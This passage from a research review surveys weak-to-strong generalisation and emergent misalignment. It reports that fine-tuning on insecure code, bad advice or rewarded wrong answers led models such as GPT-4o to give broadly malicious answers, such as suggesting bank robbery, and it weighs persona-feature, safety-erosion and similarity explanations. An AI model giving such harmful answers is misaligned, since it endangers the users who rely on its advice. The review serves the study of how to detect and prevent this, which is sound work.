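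Burns and colleagues also tried to raise salience directly. Before training the student on the weak preference labels, they trained it to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, without the human ratings. The share recovered rose by about 10 to 20 points, and reached 30% to 40% when they combined this step with ideal stopping. But some of the conversations contained answers from people or stronger models, so they may have given the student information about quality as well as making the concept more salient.

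Another explanation is that a student can beat its supervisor if the supervisor's errors are hard to imitate. Larger students agreed with those errors less often than smaller ones, and in further tests with artificial errors, students did better when the errors were harder to imitate. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a student's advantage is at least as large as its disagreement with the supervisor, and warns that long training can lead it to overfit the weak labels. The two explanations overlap because the student's success depends on how easy the correct answer is to learn relative to the errors. Nobody in these studies separately measured how many examples a student needs to learn the correct answer and how many it needs to learn the errors.

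Burns and colleagues don't know why the results were so much worse for predicting preferences than for the language tasks. They also suspect their setup is too favourable, because many of the language tasks probably appeared in the pretraining text in some form. A future model that learns from human supervisors might also represent human judgement very well, which would make human mistakes easy to copy.

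### When the easy rule is the unwanted one

Pretraining favours the rule the trainer wants in weak-to-strong generalisation, but it seems to favour a different one in *emergent misalignment*. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, and the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. Neither secure code nor insecure code presented as teaching material had this effect.

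*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) reproduced emergent misalignment and extended it to incorrect advice on eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank, among other things, when asked for ways to make money quickly. The training data fit both a narrow rule (give bad advice about cars) and a broad one (be harmful), and the model learned something closer to the broad one.

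A variant of the two-feature layer shows how this could happen. Suppose that one entry of the representation equals 3 on every prompt and pushes the output towards harmful answers in general. Another entry pushes the same way but equals 1 on car questions and 0 on everything else. Training on car questions requires a total push of 1. If both weights start at zero, then after training the general entry supplies 0.9 of the push and the car entry 0.1. The push is therefore still 0.9 on every other subject, and training does not correct this because the data contain only car questions.

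The general entry could supply the whole push with a weight of 1/3, while the car entry would need a weight of 1. We can therefore compare how simple two solutions are by measuring how low each gets the training loss for a given size of weight change. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared a broad and a narrow solution this way, and also by how well each withstands disturbance of the weights. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution is much easier to reach by both measures. Of the work on emergent misalignment discussed here, this study comes closest to measuring simplicity, because it compares two solutions to the same task.

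Zhang and colleagues instead fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that fitted the training data equally well but produced better behavior elsewhere. They found none with a meaningful difference. This is weak support for the idea that the narrow solution is hard to reach. In the two-entry example, the step size affects how quickly the weights grow but not their ratio, so changing the schedule alone could not produce the narrow solution even if it were only slightly harder to reach.

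### Competing explanations

Wang and colleagues explain the broad solution in terms of *personas*, kinds of character that the model learned from its pretraining text. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, to find what fine-tuning had changed. Of about 2.1 million features, ten had the most control over misalignment. Strengthening one of them, which they call the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

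"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" also found broad misalignment after reinforcement learning on o3-mini, where a grader rewarded incorrect answers. A reward is a single number and conveys far less than a full written answer, so the paper infers that broad misalignment is "easy to specify" and probably uses a representation the model already had. This evidence about simplicity is indirect because the paper did not measure how hard narrow misalignment would be to learn.

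Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, matched persona features in four open models to a million web documents and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five most important attention-head locations were the same in every misaligned model it compared. These results support a shared mechanism, but finding that a feature exists and controls behaviour doesn't establish that it was the simplest way to fit the data.

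*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues instead that narrow fine-tuning erodes earlier safety training. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning on the highest-rated human answers to chemistry questions also caused broad misalignment, though less than fine-tuning on the lowest-rated ones. But erosion can't be the whole explanation. After supervised fine-tuning, Wang and colleagues found about as much misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training as in the safety-trained version. Before fine-tuning, the version without safety training gave misaligned answers to only 7% of prompts.

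A third possibility is that the model represents the training and test questions as more alike than people would judge them to be. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses the similarity of representations to examine whether the spread of misalignment is surprising given the base model. This similarity is the same idea as a large kernel value between two inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that fine-tuning moved the representations of training and test prompts in similar directions, and more so where the prompts already overlapped. The model's activity on the test questions before fine-tuning predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. Pretraining and earlier tuning therefore influence how far the misalignment spreads, but the training data must matter as well.

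The size of the effect is also in dispute. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that measured rates vary substantially with the judge and threshold, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but found it sensitive to superficial properties of the data. At first, 40 examples of safe financial advice seemed to realign the model and protect it against further bad advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. This casts doubt on using rapid realignment as evidence that misalignment is shallow, as in Wang and colleagues' earlier report that about 200 harmless examples fully reversed the effect of insecure code.

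All of these studies started from pretrained models. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead changed the pretraining data, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Adding more documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behaviour, while adding more about well-behaved AI reduced misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Later training weakened both effects but didn't remove them. The experiment provides causal evidence that pretraining text affects how a model tends to behave, but it didn't measure how much training a model would need to learn a narrow rule instead of a broad one.
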